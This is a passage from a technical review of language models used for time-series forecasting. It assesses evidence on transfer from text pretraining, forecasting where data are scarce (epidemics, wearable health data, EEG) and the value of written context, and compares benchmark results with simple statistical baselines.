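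Random tokens differ from real text in both the words and their order, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. Shuffling the words of the same passages would have shown how much of the result depends on order.

### Forecasting with a retrieved curve

Roger and colleagues then tested whether the text curves could forecast real time series. They took 500 real series of 512 steps each. For each series, they retrieved the text curve, out of 10,000, that was closest to the first 256 steps and used its second half as the forecast. The average MSE was 1.91, 16% lower than the 2.27 from repeating the last observed value.

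The retrieved curve had a lower error than repeating one value on only 37% of the series. In those cases its median error was four times lower, because repeating one value fails badly after a jump. In the most favourable example, the error was 0.42 for the retrieved curve and 11.7 for the repeated value. A few such cases can give the retrieved curve a lower average error even though repeating one value was better on nearly two-thirds of the series.

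Repeating the last value is also a weak baseline over 256 steps. If the researchers standardised each whole window, as they did for the linear map, an unrelated curve would score about 2, and a flat line at the window's average would score about 1. A forecaster who sees half the window doesn't know that average exactly, but the comparison suggests that a score of 1.91 is poor. The paper calls the results competitive, but doesn't compare them with a seasonal naive forecast, copying from the series' own past, or retrieval from 10,000 real series. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that text states contain useful dynamics.

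### Gradients that point the same way

A training step changes the weights in the direction that lowers the error on a batch of examples. If two series require opposite changes, improving one forecast worsens the other. Roger and colleagues measured how similar these changes are by computing the gradient (the direction of change) separately for 32 held-out series and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs. An average of 1 means that all the gradients point in the same direction.

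In the text-trained network, agreement between series was high from the first step, and the error fell immediately. In the random network, agreement stayed near zero until between steps 64 and 256, when the error also began to fall. This describes well why text-trained networks learn faster, but it doesn't identify what they carried over from text, because series can agree for a trivial reason. For example, if the new network favours the same wrong bins for every input, all 32 series will need the same correction.

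Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of geometry from that of the starting weights' statistics. Studies of image networks show that these statistics can matter a lot. *Transfusion* (2019) found that medical-image networks converged faster from random weights with the mean and variance of pretrained ones than from ordinary random weights. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that pretrained weights sped up training even on images cut into shuffled blocks, where the learned visual features were no longer useful.

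Scale does not explain all of the benefit of pretraining in those networks either. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) found that the weights of one kind of layer had grown more than tenfold in pretraining, and that their benefit disappeared after rescaling. The benefit from the convolutional layers remained. The forecasting experiment lacks the obvious control, a random network rescaled layer by layer to match the text-trained one, which Lu and colleagues used with GPT-2.

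### What fine-tuning changes

If text has already built a suitable space, fine-tuning should only select from it. Roger and colleagues tracked this with effective rank, which measures how many directions the states spread across:

erank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i),

where p_i is the share of the total variance along direction i. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, and shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4.

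On time series, the random network's average effective rank fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 training steps. The text-trained network's fell from about 50 to 27, and its middle layers used more directions after training than before. The researchers infer that the random network first has to compress its states, while the text-trained one can skip that stage. Training on time series also made the text-trained network worse at predicting text, and its effective rank on Wikipedia text fell from about 165 to 25.

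LoRA, which makes only low-rank changes, kept much of the head start, and this is the other argument for a ready-made space. But the random networks eventually caught up even with most of their weights frozen, so low-rank changes can be enough without any text-trained structure to select from. In Qiu and colleagues' larger study, training all of GPT-2's weights gave the best results, ahead of both LoRA and training only the position embeddings and normalisation, so small changes did not capture the full benefit.

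The text-trained and random starts also led to similar internal structure. Roger and colleagues fed five artificial series, including sine, square and sawtooth waves, to the fully trained networks and compared their middle layers using CKA, a similarity score that ignores rotation and scale and equals 1 for identical structure. The scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.988. The random start gave a simpler layout, with 72–73% of the variance for a sine wave in two directions, against 25–41% for the text-trained start in the layers they compared. Any network that tracks a simple wave's phase might get a high CKA score on these series. Still, the similarity suggests that training on time series alone can build nearly the same structure, and that pretraining on text only provides it earlier.

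This is hard to reconcile with the geometric account of Zheng and colleagues. They attribute poor transfer to time-series vectors that spread across too few directions, and they try to fix it by spreading the vectors across more. In Roger's experiments, a network whose states had collapsed to about ten directions forecast about as well as one with nearly three times as many. The two groups measure different things in different models, but their accounts conflict on whether using more directions improves forecasts.

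### Features and parts shared with text

Roger and colleagues also looked for individual features that respond to both text and time series. For each layer, they trained a crosscoder, a small network that describes the states of two models with a common set of features. One model was the original Qwen3, given series as decimal numbers, and the other was the fine-tuned version, given series as bins. They then searched Wikipedia for the passages that most activated the shared features.

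A feature in layer 10 responded to series that jump from a low level to a plateau, and to passages full of measurements and unit conversions. One in layer 9 responded to volatile series and to accounts of tropical storms. One in layer 7 responded to isolated spikes and to minute-by-minute accounts of naval battles. A feature in layer 8 responded to missing values in a series and to placeholders for unknown words in text.

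The researchers chose these four features because their links were the clearest, but many pairs of patterns can look alike after the fact. The link with measurements may be partly built in, since the original model read its series as written numbers. The missing-value feature is the most convincing, because a gap means much the same thing in text and time series.

Switching off parts of the network gives more direct evidence. In the version that kept the original text model's inner layers, the researchers disabled each of the 476 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in turn. They compared the damage on artificial periodic series with that on noise, trends and random walks. The two most important parts for periodic series were a head and the feed-forward block in the same early layer. Disabling both raised the loss by 15.5, about 1.5 times the sum of their separate effects, which suggests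 they work together.

Disabling the five most important parts also damaged text prediction, most of all in passages with lists and repeated sentence patterns. This is consistent with the model using the same parts to handle repetition in text and time series. However, the average loss on text rose by 4.53, which makes the correct next token about 90 times less probable and suggests that these parts do basic processing on all text. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and note that some of the worst-affected passages show no obvious repetition. Disabling five other parts chosen at random would have been a useful comparison. *Beyond Semantics* included a comparison of this kind for induction heads.

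### Evidence from another group's readout

In 2026, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues at the University of Texas at San Antonio ran a comparable test with several larger models in *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*. They gave the models series to classify, such as recordings of muscle activity and human movement, and trained a linear classifier on the models' frozen states. They measured performance by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifiers scored far higher than the models' own written answers, so the states held information that prompting failed to use.

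A model with random weights also did well. When the series were written as digits, its classifier had an average F1 of 0.572, compared with 0.547 for Llama, 0.579 for Mistral and 0.633 for Qwen. Two text-only models, Gemma and GPT-oss, scored 0.596 and 0.466. Text training therefore gave no consistent advantage when the input was only digits, as the architecture explanation predicts. Llama clearly outperformed the random model only when the input included a plot of the series, which draws on Llama's training with images.

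Schumacher and colleagues used only one random model and caution that a classifier may rely on simple cues such as the range of values. They also tested classification, which does not require a network to continue a series. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about readouts in general, because a random transformer can mix its inputs into enough different combinations for a linear classifier to find useful ones.

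### Structure or meaning?

Roger and colleagues conclude that transfer is "geometric rather than semantic". The evidence that it is not semantic is stronger than the evidence that it is geometric, because Flan-T5 and Qwen3 are better at language than T5 and GPT-2 but were not clearly better starting points for forecasting.

Pretraining on data without any meaning can also help. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) trained a transformer on random data passed through random computations, and the model then learned real datasets faster and generalised better. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) pretrained a model on sequences generated by formal rules, then trained it on molecules. This lowered the error in predicting one chemical property by 3.5%. Shuffling the order within the generated sequences, which kept the same symbols and lengths,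 made the error 2.5% higher than with no such pretraining. In that case the model carried over what it had learned from the order of the symbols, and neither meaning nor suitably scaled weights could explain the gain.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) distinguishes regularities that help predict almost any sequence from facts about a particular world, which only data from that world can supply. Repetition and gradual change are regularities. The rise in umbrella sales before a rainy season is a fact about a particular world, and a network that receives only binned sales figures cannot connect them with what it read about umbrellas.

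The evidence for the "geometric" half of the claim is weaker. Copying mechanisms, smoothly changing states or well-scaled weights could also explain the linear map, the retrieval and the gradients. These experiments all used Qwen3-0.6B, one collection of series and one binning method.

The experiments could not have shown much benefit from knowing what words mean, because the networks that learned to forecast received only numbers. Qiu and colleagues' forecasts became noticeably worse when they left out their written prompt, especially on unfamiliar datasets, so knowledge of words may help a network that receives text.

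## Does text pretraining help in fields with little data?

Language models have helped in some fields where data are scarce, but mostly when they received written information along with the numbers. With numbers alone, simple statistical methods often did about as well. The main studies did not compare these models with the same network trained from random weights, so it is still unclear whether text-trained weights can make up for missing measurements in these fields.

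Most of the benchmark experiments imitated scarcity by cutting down a large public dataset, as Tan and colleagues did by training on 10% of the data. In real shortages, by contrast, a new disease has no earlier years to learn from, a study of wearable devices may have a few dozen labelled examples, and a county's older hospital records may describe an epidemic that has since changed.

### Why simple methods are hard to beat on short histories

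Every number that a model estimates from the data adds some error. Suppose a forecaster fits a linear model with p weights to n past examples. If the model has the right form and the noise has variance σ², its expected squared error on new data is roughly

σ² · (1 + p / n).

A model with p weights fitted to n observations has an expected squared error of about σ²(1 + p / n), where σ² is the variance of the unpredictable noise and σ² · p / n is the error added by estimating the weights. Repeating the last value, or the value one season earlier, requires no estimation. If such a rule misses by a further amount b because it ignores some pattern, its squared error is about σ² + b². The fitted model is therefore more accurate only when n is greater than p · σ² / b².

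Suppose the noise in a clinic's weekly counts has a standard deviation of 4 patients, and the naive rule's forecasts are also off by 2 patients because it ignores a trend. A model with five weights then needs more than 5 × 16 / 4 = 20 weeks of data to beat the rule, and one with 100 weights needs more than 400 weeks, or almost eight years.

Exponential smoothing and ARIMA do well on short series because they estimate only a few numbers and assume in advance that recent values matter most. Text pretraining offers a similar advantage in principle, since pretrained weights do not count towards p, the number of parameters fitted to the series. However, the encoder and decoder do count, and in adapted language models they can have more than a million weights.

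### Eight weeks of hospital figures

During an epidemic, old data can become less useful as variants, policies and reporting practices change. In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, Makkuni and Joshi (2026) say that only eight to ten past values are reliable, while a time-series foundation model such as MOMENT may need 512. They forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations one week ahead in 60 Pennsylvania counties, giving each method only the previous eight weeks of data.

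A language model given the county's name and the eight numbers followed the broad trends, but it did not consistently beat repeating the last value, an autoregressive model (which predicts each week from the one before) or exponential smoothing. The choice of target favoured repeating the last value, because each weekly figure was a 14-day average and neighbouring weeks shared half of their days.

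The researchers then used the language model only to predict next week's intensive-care beds, ventilator use and web searches about loss of smell and taste, and a regression turned those predictions into a hospital forecast. This forecast was more stable than one from a regression on the recorded indicators, but it did not always beat the simpler methods. The formula above suggests why. The autoregressive model estimates two weights from seven pairs of weeks, which adds about 29% to the error. Including the three indicators raises this to five weights and at least 71%, so the indicators have to be very informative to improve the forecast.

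### Monthly counts for 79 diseases

In *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had longer records but treated each series separately. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on 111 monthly series of cases or deaths from China and the United States. Each Chinese series had about 116 months of training data, and each American series had fewer than 60. They compared the model with ARIMA, exponential smoothing, two volatility models, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

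The language model had the best average rank of the seven methods, but only its 0.72-rank lead over XGBoost was statistically significant. It led ARIMA and exponential smoothing by 0.19 ranks each. Even the XGBoost result is weaker than it looks, because the pooled test counts every series three times, once for each error measure. When each measure was tested separately, the lead over XGBoost was significant only for MAE. On blood-borne diseases, the language model ranked significantly worse than both XGBoost and exponential smoothing.

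The two volatility models make this a weak test. Wu and colleagues gave them a constant mean, so each model predicted the same number for every future month. The language model's overall lead over them was not significant either. On case counts for HIV and sexually transmitted diseases, one of these flat forecasts had a median percentage error of 13%, against 23% for the language model. The language model did significantly better than the flat forecasts on intestinal infections, several of which peak in summer. A seasonal naive forecast would also have captured those peaks, but the study did not include one.

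The example prompt contains the month, the disease and whether to predict cases or deaths, but no past counts, so the language model probably did not continue the series. Fine-tuning therefore taught it to map a date to a number, which is closer to fitting a curve than to the pattern continuation that might carry over from text. The study did not test a model with random weights. It also excluded diseases with short surveillance records or very irregular outbreaks, where help from outside data would matter most.

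### A new disease with written reports

PandemicLLM, a model for forecasting COVID-19 hospitalisations, made better use of language. *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used 104 weeks of data for each of the 50 US states, or 5,200 records. The disease was new, but the 50 related series partly made up for the short history. Each prompt described the state's population, health system, vaccination, policies and current virus variants in about 300 words. A small recurrent network, trained from scratch, turned the recent hospital figures into a vector that went into the prompt.

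The backbone was LLaMA-2 with its transformer layers frozen. It chose one of five categories, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. In a 16-week test that began in September 2022, the results were:

| Accuracy | One week ahead | Three weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| PandemicLLM, three sizes | 55.4–57.1% | 45.4–48.6% |
| Small recurrent network (GRU) | 46.8% | 37.8% |
| PrevTrend | 47.1% | 34.3% |
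| ARIMA | 41.6% | 36.7% |

PrevTrend is a simple rule that uses the latest distribution of categories across the states as its forecast. PandemicLLM chose the right category more often, but its probabilities for the next week were hardly better. On the Brier score, which measures the error of probability forecasts (lower is better), PrevTrend scored 0.660 and the three sizes of PandemicLLM scored between 0.634 and 0.668.

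The competing models received only numbers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pretrained weights from that of the extra information. Adding the recurrent network raised accuracy by 17% to 24% compared with describing the hospital figures in words. If those are relative gains, the version without the network was about as accurate as PrevTrend at forecasting one week ahead. Much of the lead therefore depended on a component trained only on pandemic data.

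The other test compared forecasts with and without the information about variants. When the BQ.1 variant spread in late 2022, adding official descriptions of it and its share of infections lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's weighted error on three-week forecasts by 28.2%, with no retraining. A numerical model could have used the shares, but not the descriptions. This is the clearest benefit from text in the epidemic studies, but it came from new written facts, not from a better ability to continue a series. The main comparisons did not include a backbone with random weights.

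The test covered one autumn and early winter, when hospitalisations in most states fell and then rose together, so its 800 state-weeks provide far fewer than 800 independent observations. The published version, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (2025), extended the test to 19 months and still reported better performance than existing models.

### Influenza in ten regions

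Studies that compare whole epidemic-forecasting systems disagree on how well language models perform. *EpiLLM* (Gong, Zheng and Gu, 2025) adapted a language model to infection counts and mobility data, and it beat existing methods on COVID-19 datasets. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 deep-learning models on influenza and found that language-model methods did worse than numerical forecasters. The studies used different diseases and inputs, and EpiLLM's better results don't show what the text-trained weights contributed.

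The influenza study used about 1,000 weekly values for each of ten US regions and forecast one to four weeks ahead. Some tests held out entire regions. The researchers used only the figures available on each forecast date, since health agencies later revise their counts. The best model was the researchers' own combination of several pretrained forecasters, and the 17 models did not include classical statistical ones.

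Jafari and colleagues also criticise the Illness benchmark. It has no regional data, and its horizons are far longer than the few weeks that US health agencies plan for. The last fifth of the record, which is usually used for testing, has room for only three non-overlapping 60-week forecasts. Papers report inconsistent scores for the same baselines. A win or loss on Illness is therefore weak evidence about real flu forecasting.

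### A few labelled heartbeats

In medicine, measurements may be plentiful while expert labels are rare. Liu, McDuff and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Health Learners*, tested whether a language model could learn from 3, 10 or 25 examples. They froze PaLM, a Google model with 24 billion parameters, and trained only a vector of 4,096 numbers included with each prompt. The baseline was a small neural network trained on the same examples. The nine tasks involved classification or estimation from heart, movement and Fitbit data, not forecasting, but the comparison tested the value of text pretraining when examples are few.

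With 25 examples PaLM beat the small network on all nine tasks, and with three it did so on six. On six tasks the researchers also compared a prompt containing only the numbers with one that said what the numbers were, for example intervals between heartbeats. Accuracy on the four classification tasks, with 25 examples, shows what the description added:

| Task | Small network | PaLM, numbers only | PaLM, numbers and description |
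|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation) | 75.0% | 75.6% | 89.0% |
| Slow heartbeat | 86.0% | 79.0% | 92.0% |
| Fast heartbeat | 61.0% | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Walking or running | 64.0% | 68.0% | 85.0% |
| Average | 71.5% | 75.2% | 88.5% |

Removing the description cut PaLM's average lead by nearly four fifths. A network with random weights could not have used the description, so the gain comes from text pretraining. But the model used what it had learned about hearts and movement, which doesn't help with an unlabelled column of numbers.

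The study had no simple baselines, which would have performed best on some tasks. One task was to calculate heart rate from the intervals between beats, which is 60 divided by the average interval in seconds. PaLM was off by 5 beats per minute and the small network by 20, while the formula would have given the exact answer. The researchers defined a slow heartbeat as an average rate below 60 beats per minute, so comparing the average with 60 should classify almost every recording correctly.

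Without any tuning, PaLM scored 50% on atrial fibrillation, the same as guessing. *Health-LLM* (2024) tested twelve language models on ten health tasks with wearable data, however, and found zero-shot results comparable to those of models trained for each task.

### Brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Recordings are expensive, and laboratories use different numbers of electrodes and different procedures, so their data may be hard to combine. Bayazi, Ghonia and colleagues found positive transfer from T5's text-trained weights to EEG in *General-Purpose Brain Foundation Models for Time-Series Neuroimaging Data* (2024). Riachi and colleagues chose T5 for their experiments partly because of this result. Riachi and Irina Rish co-wrote both papers, so the two papers are not independent.

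The group's released model is not a test of transfer from text. According to cerc-aai's model card for *General-Purpose Brain Foundation Models for Time-Series Neuroimaging Data*, the researchers fine-tuned the large version of Chronos on EEG recordings from 2,417 people. Chronos had started from random weights, so what the released model learned before the EEG training came from other time series.

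EEG data is also less scarce than one laboratory's recordings might suggest. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes NeuroLM, a language model adapted to EEG and trained on about 25,000 hours of recordings. In *Leveraging Generic Time Series Foundation Models for EEG Classification*, a model pretrained only on synthetic time series, with no text, consistently beat EEGNet, a common network for EEG, on tasks such as recognising sleep stages. Any gain from text-trained weights on EEG would therefore need to be compared with the gain from synthetic data, which is easy to generate.

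### New buildings, new products and national economies

A new building or product is an extreme case, because it has no history. The 2024 survey by Zhang, Chowdhury and colleagues lists methods that use prompts to forecast energy load and customer visits, but such prompts usually put past values into sentences, so they help only after some data exist. On the first day, a forecaster can still use records from similar buildings or a written description of the new one. The sensible baseline is the average daily profile of similar buildings, scaled by floor area, or for a product, the first weeks' sales of comparable launches.

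Macroeconomic series are short, and researchers can only lengthen them by waiting. Forty years of quarterly figures contain 160 values. Few of these can be used for testing, because a model may have memorised values that appeared in its training text. If that text ended a year ago, each series has only four unseen quarters. Testing on 30 countries would give 120 outcomes, but recessions often hit many countries at once, so the effective number is much smaller.

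### What a sound low-data test needs

Researchers should train on several amounts of data, because a test at one size cannot show whether the advantage of text pretraining grows as data become scarcer. They should shorten the history and reduce the number of related series separately, because these are different kinds of scarcity. They should also shrink the validation data. Information from the excluded data can easily get in through normalisation. *QiYao-I* (2026), a paper on a time-series foundation model for irregularly sampled data, reports a comparison that used 10% of the training windows to update the weights but normalised the data with statistics from the full training and validation sets.

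In other respects that comparison is a good model to follow. It used the same architecture with pretrained and random initial weights, with three random seeds. Pretraining on time series lowered the MSE by 4% and 10% on two datasets and by under 1% on a third, where the MAE rose slightly. But all the runs used the same 10% of the data, so the seeds capture the randomness of training and not the variation from having different data. In PaLM's atrial fibrillation test, accuracy went from 85% with three examples to 75% with ten and 89% with 25. With 100 test cases, each score has a standard error of roughly four percentage points, and the choice of examples adds more uncertainty. Repeating the test with different examples would show whether the drop at ten was real.

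The baselines should include the last value, the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and a small linear model, all fitted to the same reduced data. The outcomes should date from after the language model's training text ends. Four of the field studies compare as follows:

| Study | Training sizes | Repetition | Simple baselines | Test data newer than the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
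| Liu, McDuff and colleagues | 3, 10 and 25 examples | one result per size | none | private Fitbit data in two tasks |
| Du and colleagues (2024) | one | one split by date | PrevTrend, ARIMA | mostly |
| Wu and colleagues | one per series | one split by date | ARIMA, exponential smoothing | mostly not |
| Makkuni and Joshi | eight weeks | rolling forecasts, three runs | last value, autoregressive model, exponential smoothing | public pandemic figures |

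None of these studies meets every requirement. Meta says LLaMA-2's pretraining text ends in September 2022, just as the PandemicLLM test began. Wu and colleagues tested mostly on months before Qwen-2.5's release, but they checked for memorisation by asking the untuned model for the counts directly. Its median error was more than a million cases, so it is unlikely to have memorised them.

To find where a gain comes from, researchers need to test text-trained and random weights, each with and without a description in the input. Comparing the two sets of weights on numbers alone measures what text pretraining contributes to forecasting. The change in the text-trained network's accuracy when the description is added measures the value of the written information.

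A forecaster with a single short series cannot repeat the test on different subsets. The closest substitute is to forecast from each past date using only the earlier values, then compare the errors with those of the simple baselines. With eight weeks of data and four needed to start, only four one-week-ahead forecasts are possible, too few to tell a good method from a lucky one. Pooling the errors from several similar clinics would give a more reliable answer, even if each clinic keeps its records private.

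## Do written facts about a series improve its forecast?

Written facts can improve a forecast a great deal when they contain information that the past values lack. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok et al., 2024) found that adding text cut the error of its best language model by two-thirds. The news and reports that usually accompany real series help much less reliably. In both cases, a model that has learned from text what a public holiday or a factory closure means needs fewer past examples of one. Text replaces data differently here than it does when a model copies or continues patterns.

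### What one sentence is worth

The clinic from the start of the report counted 20, 24, 22, 26, 28 and 30 patients over six weeks. Suppose it will close for repairs on three of next week's five working days. The counts contain no sign of this, and sixty more would not help, because the repairs are unrelated to patient numbers. A model that continues the series forecasts about 30 patients. Given the sentence "The clinic will be closed from Monday to Wednesday", a model can work out that two open days out of five should bring about 12 patients.

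The sentence supplies the date of the closure, which no amount of past data could. A forecaster could, however, learn the effect of a closure from earlier ones. Suppose the counts vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of 4, and the forecaster knows the clinic's normal level. After k earlier closures, the expected squared error for the next closed week is 16 · (1 + 1/k), which is 32 with one closure and 20 with four. A language model with no closures to learn from forecasts 12 patients. If some patients rebook for the open days, so that 14 come on average, its expected squared error is 16 + 2² = 20. Matching that error from past data alone would take four closures, or eight years of records at one closure every two years.

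General knowledge can also be wrong about a particular place. If 17 patients come on average, the squared error is 16 + 5² = 41, which is higher than the error from learning from a single closure.

### Conditioning numbers on text

To use such a sentence, a model has to produce a distribution over future values that depends on both the numbers and the words. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, did this without any training. Their prompt contains a text T and then the known data D as pairs of a time x and a value y. It ends with the time to forecast, and the language model writes the value. For several future times, each forecast joins the prompt for the next:

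p(y₁, …, y_N | x₁, …, x_N, D, T) = Π_n p(y_n | y₁, …, y_(n−1), x₁, …, x_n, D, T).

A simpler version forecasts each time point separately. The chained version was more accurate, but its forecasts depend on the order in which the model predicts the points.

The method resembles LLMTime, but LLMTime rescales its numbers, so they would not match a sentence about a ward with 30 beds. Requeima and colleagues therefore kept the original units, although this increased errors when the values covered a wide range or included negative numbers.

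Llama-3-70B forecast 50 steps from the same two data points under different text descriptions. When the text described daily temperatures in Montreal from January, about half of the predicted distribution lay below zero. When it described temperatures from May, the forecasts moved above zero. For monthly rainfall in Singapore and San Diego, the forecasts followed each city's real seasonal pattern, though the San Diego median stayed too close to the two given points. When the text said that a share price "goes to zero on day 30", the forecast fell to zero on that day. These are illustrations without error scores, but the differences cannot have come from the two data points, which were the same each time.

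In a test on American house prices, a language model saw ten houses with their prices and then estimated the prices of 20 others. Adding bare numbers for income, population density and floor space did not improve on location alone, but adding the same numbers with labels, such as "Living Space: 1349 square feet", improved the estimates. Ten examples are too few to learn how about eight unnamed columns relate to price, and the labels let the model use relationships it had learned from text. The researchers could not rule out that the model had seen some of the data in training.

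### An early failure

Other tests from the same year had worse results. In *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 8,700 scenarios and write, for each, a description and a short program that generated a matching series. They gave GPT-4 the first 80% of each of 2,000 series and asked for the rest, with and without the description. The description, which sometimes included what would happen in the forecast period, lowered the error on 1,040 series and raised it on the others. Chance alone would lower it on about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 22, so the benefit was barely detectable. Even with the description, the forecasts were no better than repeating the median of the known values.

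GPT-4 was also poor at connecting a series with its cause. When it had to pick the right description of a series from four options, it was right 33.5% of the time, compared with 66.1% for people with data science experience and 25% for guessing. On questions comparing two series, it scored 52.7% with the series and 51.3% without them. After the researchers added wrong answers with numbers close to the right ones, its score fell to 28.4%.

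The forecasting test used LLMTime's format, in which GPT-4 had already forecast worse than GPT-3. The format also rescaled the values, so any quantities in the description no longer matched the series. The failure may come partly from how the researchers presented the numbers.

### Tasks that need the text

Williams and colleagues built a benchmark in which the text is always meant to matter. They wrote 71 tasks by hand, without language models, from 2,644 real series and a few simulated ones. For each task they chose a series, decided what written information would help, and sometimes changed the future values to match the text. Their co-authors then reviewed the task. Eleven people judged the text useful in 95% of cases.

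In one task, the text describes a heatwave that will last about three hours and raise a city's electricity use to five times the normal level. In another, a cash machine was out of service for seven days in every fourteen. A model given only the past withdrawals would forecast more gaps, but the text states that the outages will not happen again. A third task gives the load on a fan at each moment and specifies that the fan's speed rises roughly in proportion to load, up to 3,000 revolutions per minute. A load of 0.2 should therefore give about 600 revolutions per minute, which cannot be worked out from the past speeds alone.

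The benchmark scores forecasts with a version of the CRPS that gives extra weight to the steps the text concerns:

RCRPS = α · [ (1 / 2|I|) · Σ_(i in I) CRPS_i + (1 / 2|J|) · Σ_(i in J) CRPS_i + β · CRPS(v, 0) ].

I is the set of steps that the text concerns, and J is the set of all other steps. The factor α makes tasks with different units comparable. The last term penalises forecasts that break a stated limit, such as a maximum value, where v measures the violation and β is 10. In a 24-hour forecast with a three-hour heatwave, each hour of the heatwave counts seven times as much as any other hour. A model that misses the heatwave therefore scores badly even if its forecast for the other 21 hours is perfect.

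Each model produced 25 forecasts for five versions of every task. Some language models used the method of Requeima and colleagues, and others used a "direct prompt", which asks for the whole forecast at once. Lower scores are better.

| Model | With text | Without text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, direct prompt | 0.159 | 0.473 |
| Llama-3-70B, LLM Processes | 0.236 | 0.311 |
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | 0.274 | 0.441 |
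| Qwen-2.5-7B, direct prompt | 0.290 | 0.421 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, direct prompt | 0.463 | 0.305 |
| Time-LLM | 0.476 | 0.458 |
| Chronos-Large | – | 0.326 |
| ARIMA | – | 0.475 |

Text improved the large models and made the smallest one worse. Without it, the direct-prompt versions of Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o were less accurate than Chronos, so their advantage over Chronos came from the text and not from better numerical forecasting. GPT-4o ranked best or close to best on most tasks but made a few enormous errors, for example when the text used scientific notation. Time-LLM, which received the text through its prompt, did not improve with it. Williams and colleagues had followed its designers' guidelines and trained it on a single dataset, ETTh1, so it had little chance to learn to use varied text.

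The gain depends on what the text describes. For each kind of text, the last column below gives the best score of any model that used only numbers.

| Kind of text | Llama-3.1-405B with text | Llama-3.1-405B without text | Best numerical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future events | 0.075 | 0.392 | 0.292 |
| Related variables | 0.164 | 0.320 | 0.255 |
| Nature of the series | 0.174 | 0.527 | 0.302 |
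| Facts about the past | 0.146 | 0.713 | 0.140 |
| Causes | 0.398 | 0.587 | 0.438 |

Text improved the language model's forecasts most when it gave facts about the past, such as a fire department's yearly average and its busiest month. But a numerical model without the text did just as well on those tasks, so the text mostly made up for the language model's weakness with numbers. Text about future events was the hardest to replace. On those tasks, even the best numerical model had almost four times the error of Llama with text. When the text described causes, Llama did only slightly better than the numerical models.

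### Newer models

More recent language models do somewhat better. *TimeBraid* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-5.4 and 0.110 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.288 to 0.327 for time-series foundation models without text. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B (four billion parameters), to turn written context into covariates. When prompted to reason, the trained model matched GPT-4o on Context is Key, which was not part of its training.

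Some published scores cannot be compared with these. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026) notes that one system's score of 0.115 covers only part of the benchmark and that other papers use different error measures. Another method's prompt included a solved example of the same kind of task, with its true future values. For 17 of the 71 tasks, the benchmark guarded against memorised values mainly by using data newer than the training text of the models then available, but the data are not newer than the training text of models trained since.

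GIFT-Eval-CTX, whose results without context appeared earlier, gives models a far more detailed description of the future, which Liu, Yan and colleagues derived from the actual outcome. The description lists the trend, the seasonal pattern, the lowest and highest values, and the timing and size of local changes. It gives levels on a scale where 0 is the lowest past value and 100 the highest. If the past values were the clinic's first four weeks, the description of the next two would give a range of 133 to 167, or 28 to 30 patients. Forecasting the midpoint of 29 would miss each week by only 1 patient.

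With this description, GPT-5.6 Sol's error relative to a seasonal naive forecast fell from 0.953 to 0.565, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 1.109 to 0.781. TimesFM-3's error was 0.780 using only the history, so Claude needed a description of the outcome to match it, even on series that were difficult for foundation models. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement was 51% on short horizons and 25% on long ones. MoiraiAgent, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a foundation model and the ability to run code, had the lowest error, at 0.497. Language models appear to be better at interpreting a fact than at writing out hundreds of numbers consistent with it.

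A forecaster also has to find the relevant facts. *Dr-CiK* (2026) compared forecasts that used the original text with forecasts that used evidence an AI agent had collected. The agent's evidence improved the forecasts, but by less than the original text did.

### Everyday reports and news

Most real series come with text written for other purposes. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, ran tests on 14 such datasets, which combine series with clinical notes, weather reports, product descriptions and other text. They tried prompting language models with numbers and text, and joining a text model to a trained forecaster, an approach they call aligning.

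Models that used only numbers had the lowest MSE on six datasets, aligned models on six and prompted models on two. Adding text to Chronos cut its MSE on the medical data from 0.596 to 0.497, but raised it on the health data from 1.169 to 1.370. The difference across all datasets was not statistically significant. Prompted models were much worse on average. The best of them had an MSE of 0.749, compared with 0.466 for Chronos without text.

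The study found five conditions that make gains more likely. The clearest is that the text must add information missing from the series' history. In a synthetic test, a caption such as "decreasing trend" lowered the MSE only from 0.449 to 0.428 when the trend had already begun in the look-back window. When the change came exactly at the start of the forecast, the same kind of caption lowered the MSE from 0.811 to 0.477. For changes in seasonality, captions lowered it from 0.299 to 0.008 when only the text revealed the change, and gave no gain when the history already showed it. In a test on real series, summaries of the past values gave higher errors than any kind of text about the future.

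Text also helped weak forecasters more than strong ones, which have less room to improve. Among prompted language models, those with better general reasoning made better forecasts. For aligned models, accuracy depended on how they combined text and numbers. On five datasets, adding the text and number vectors gave an average MSE of 0.364, while concatenating them gave 0.419, slightly worse than using no text.

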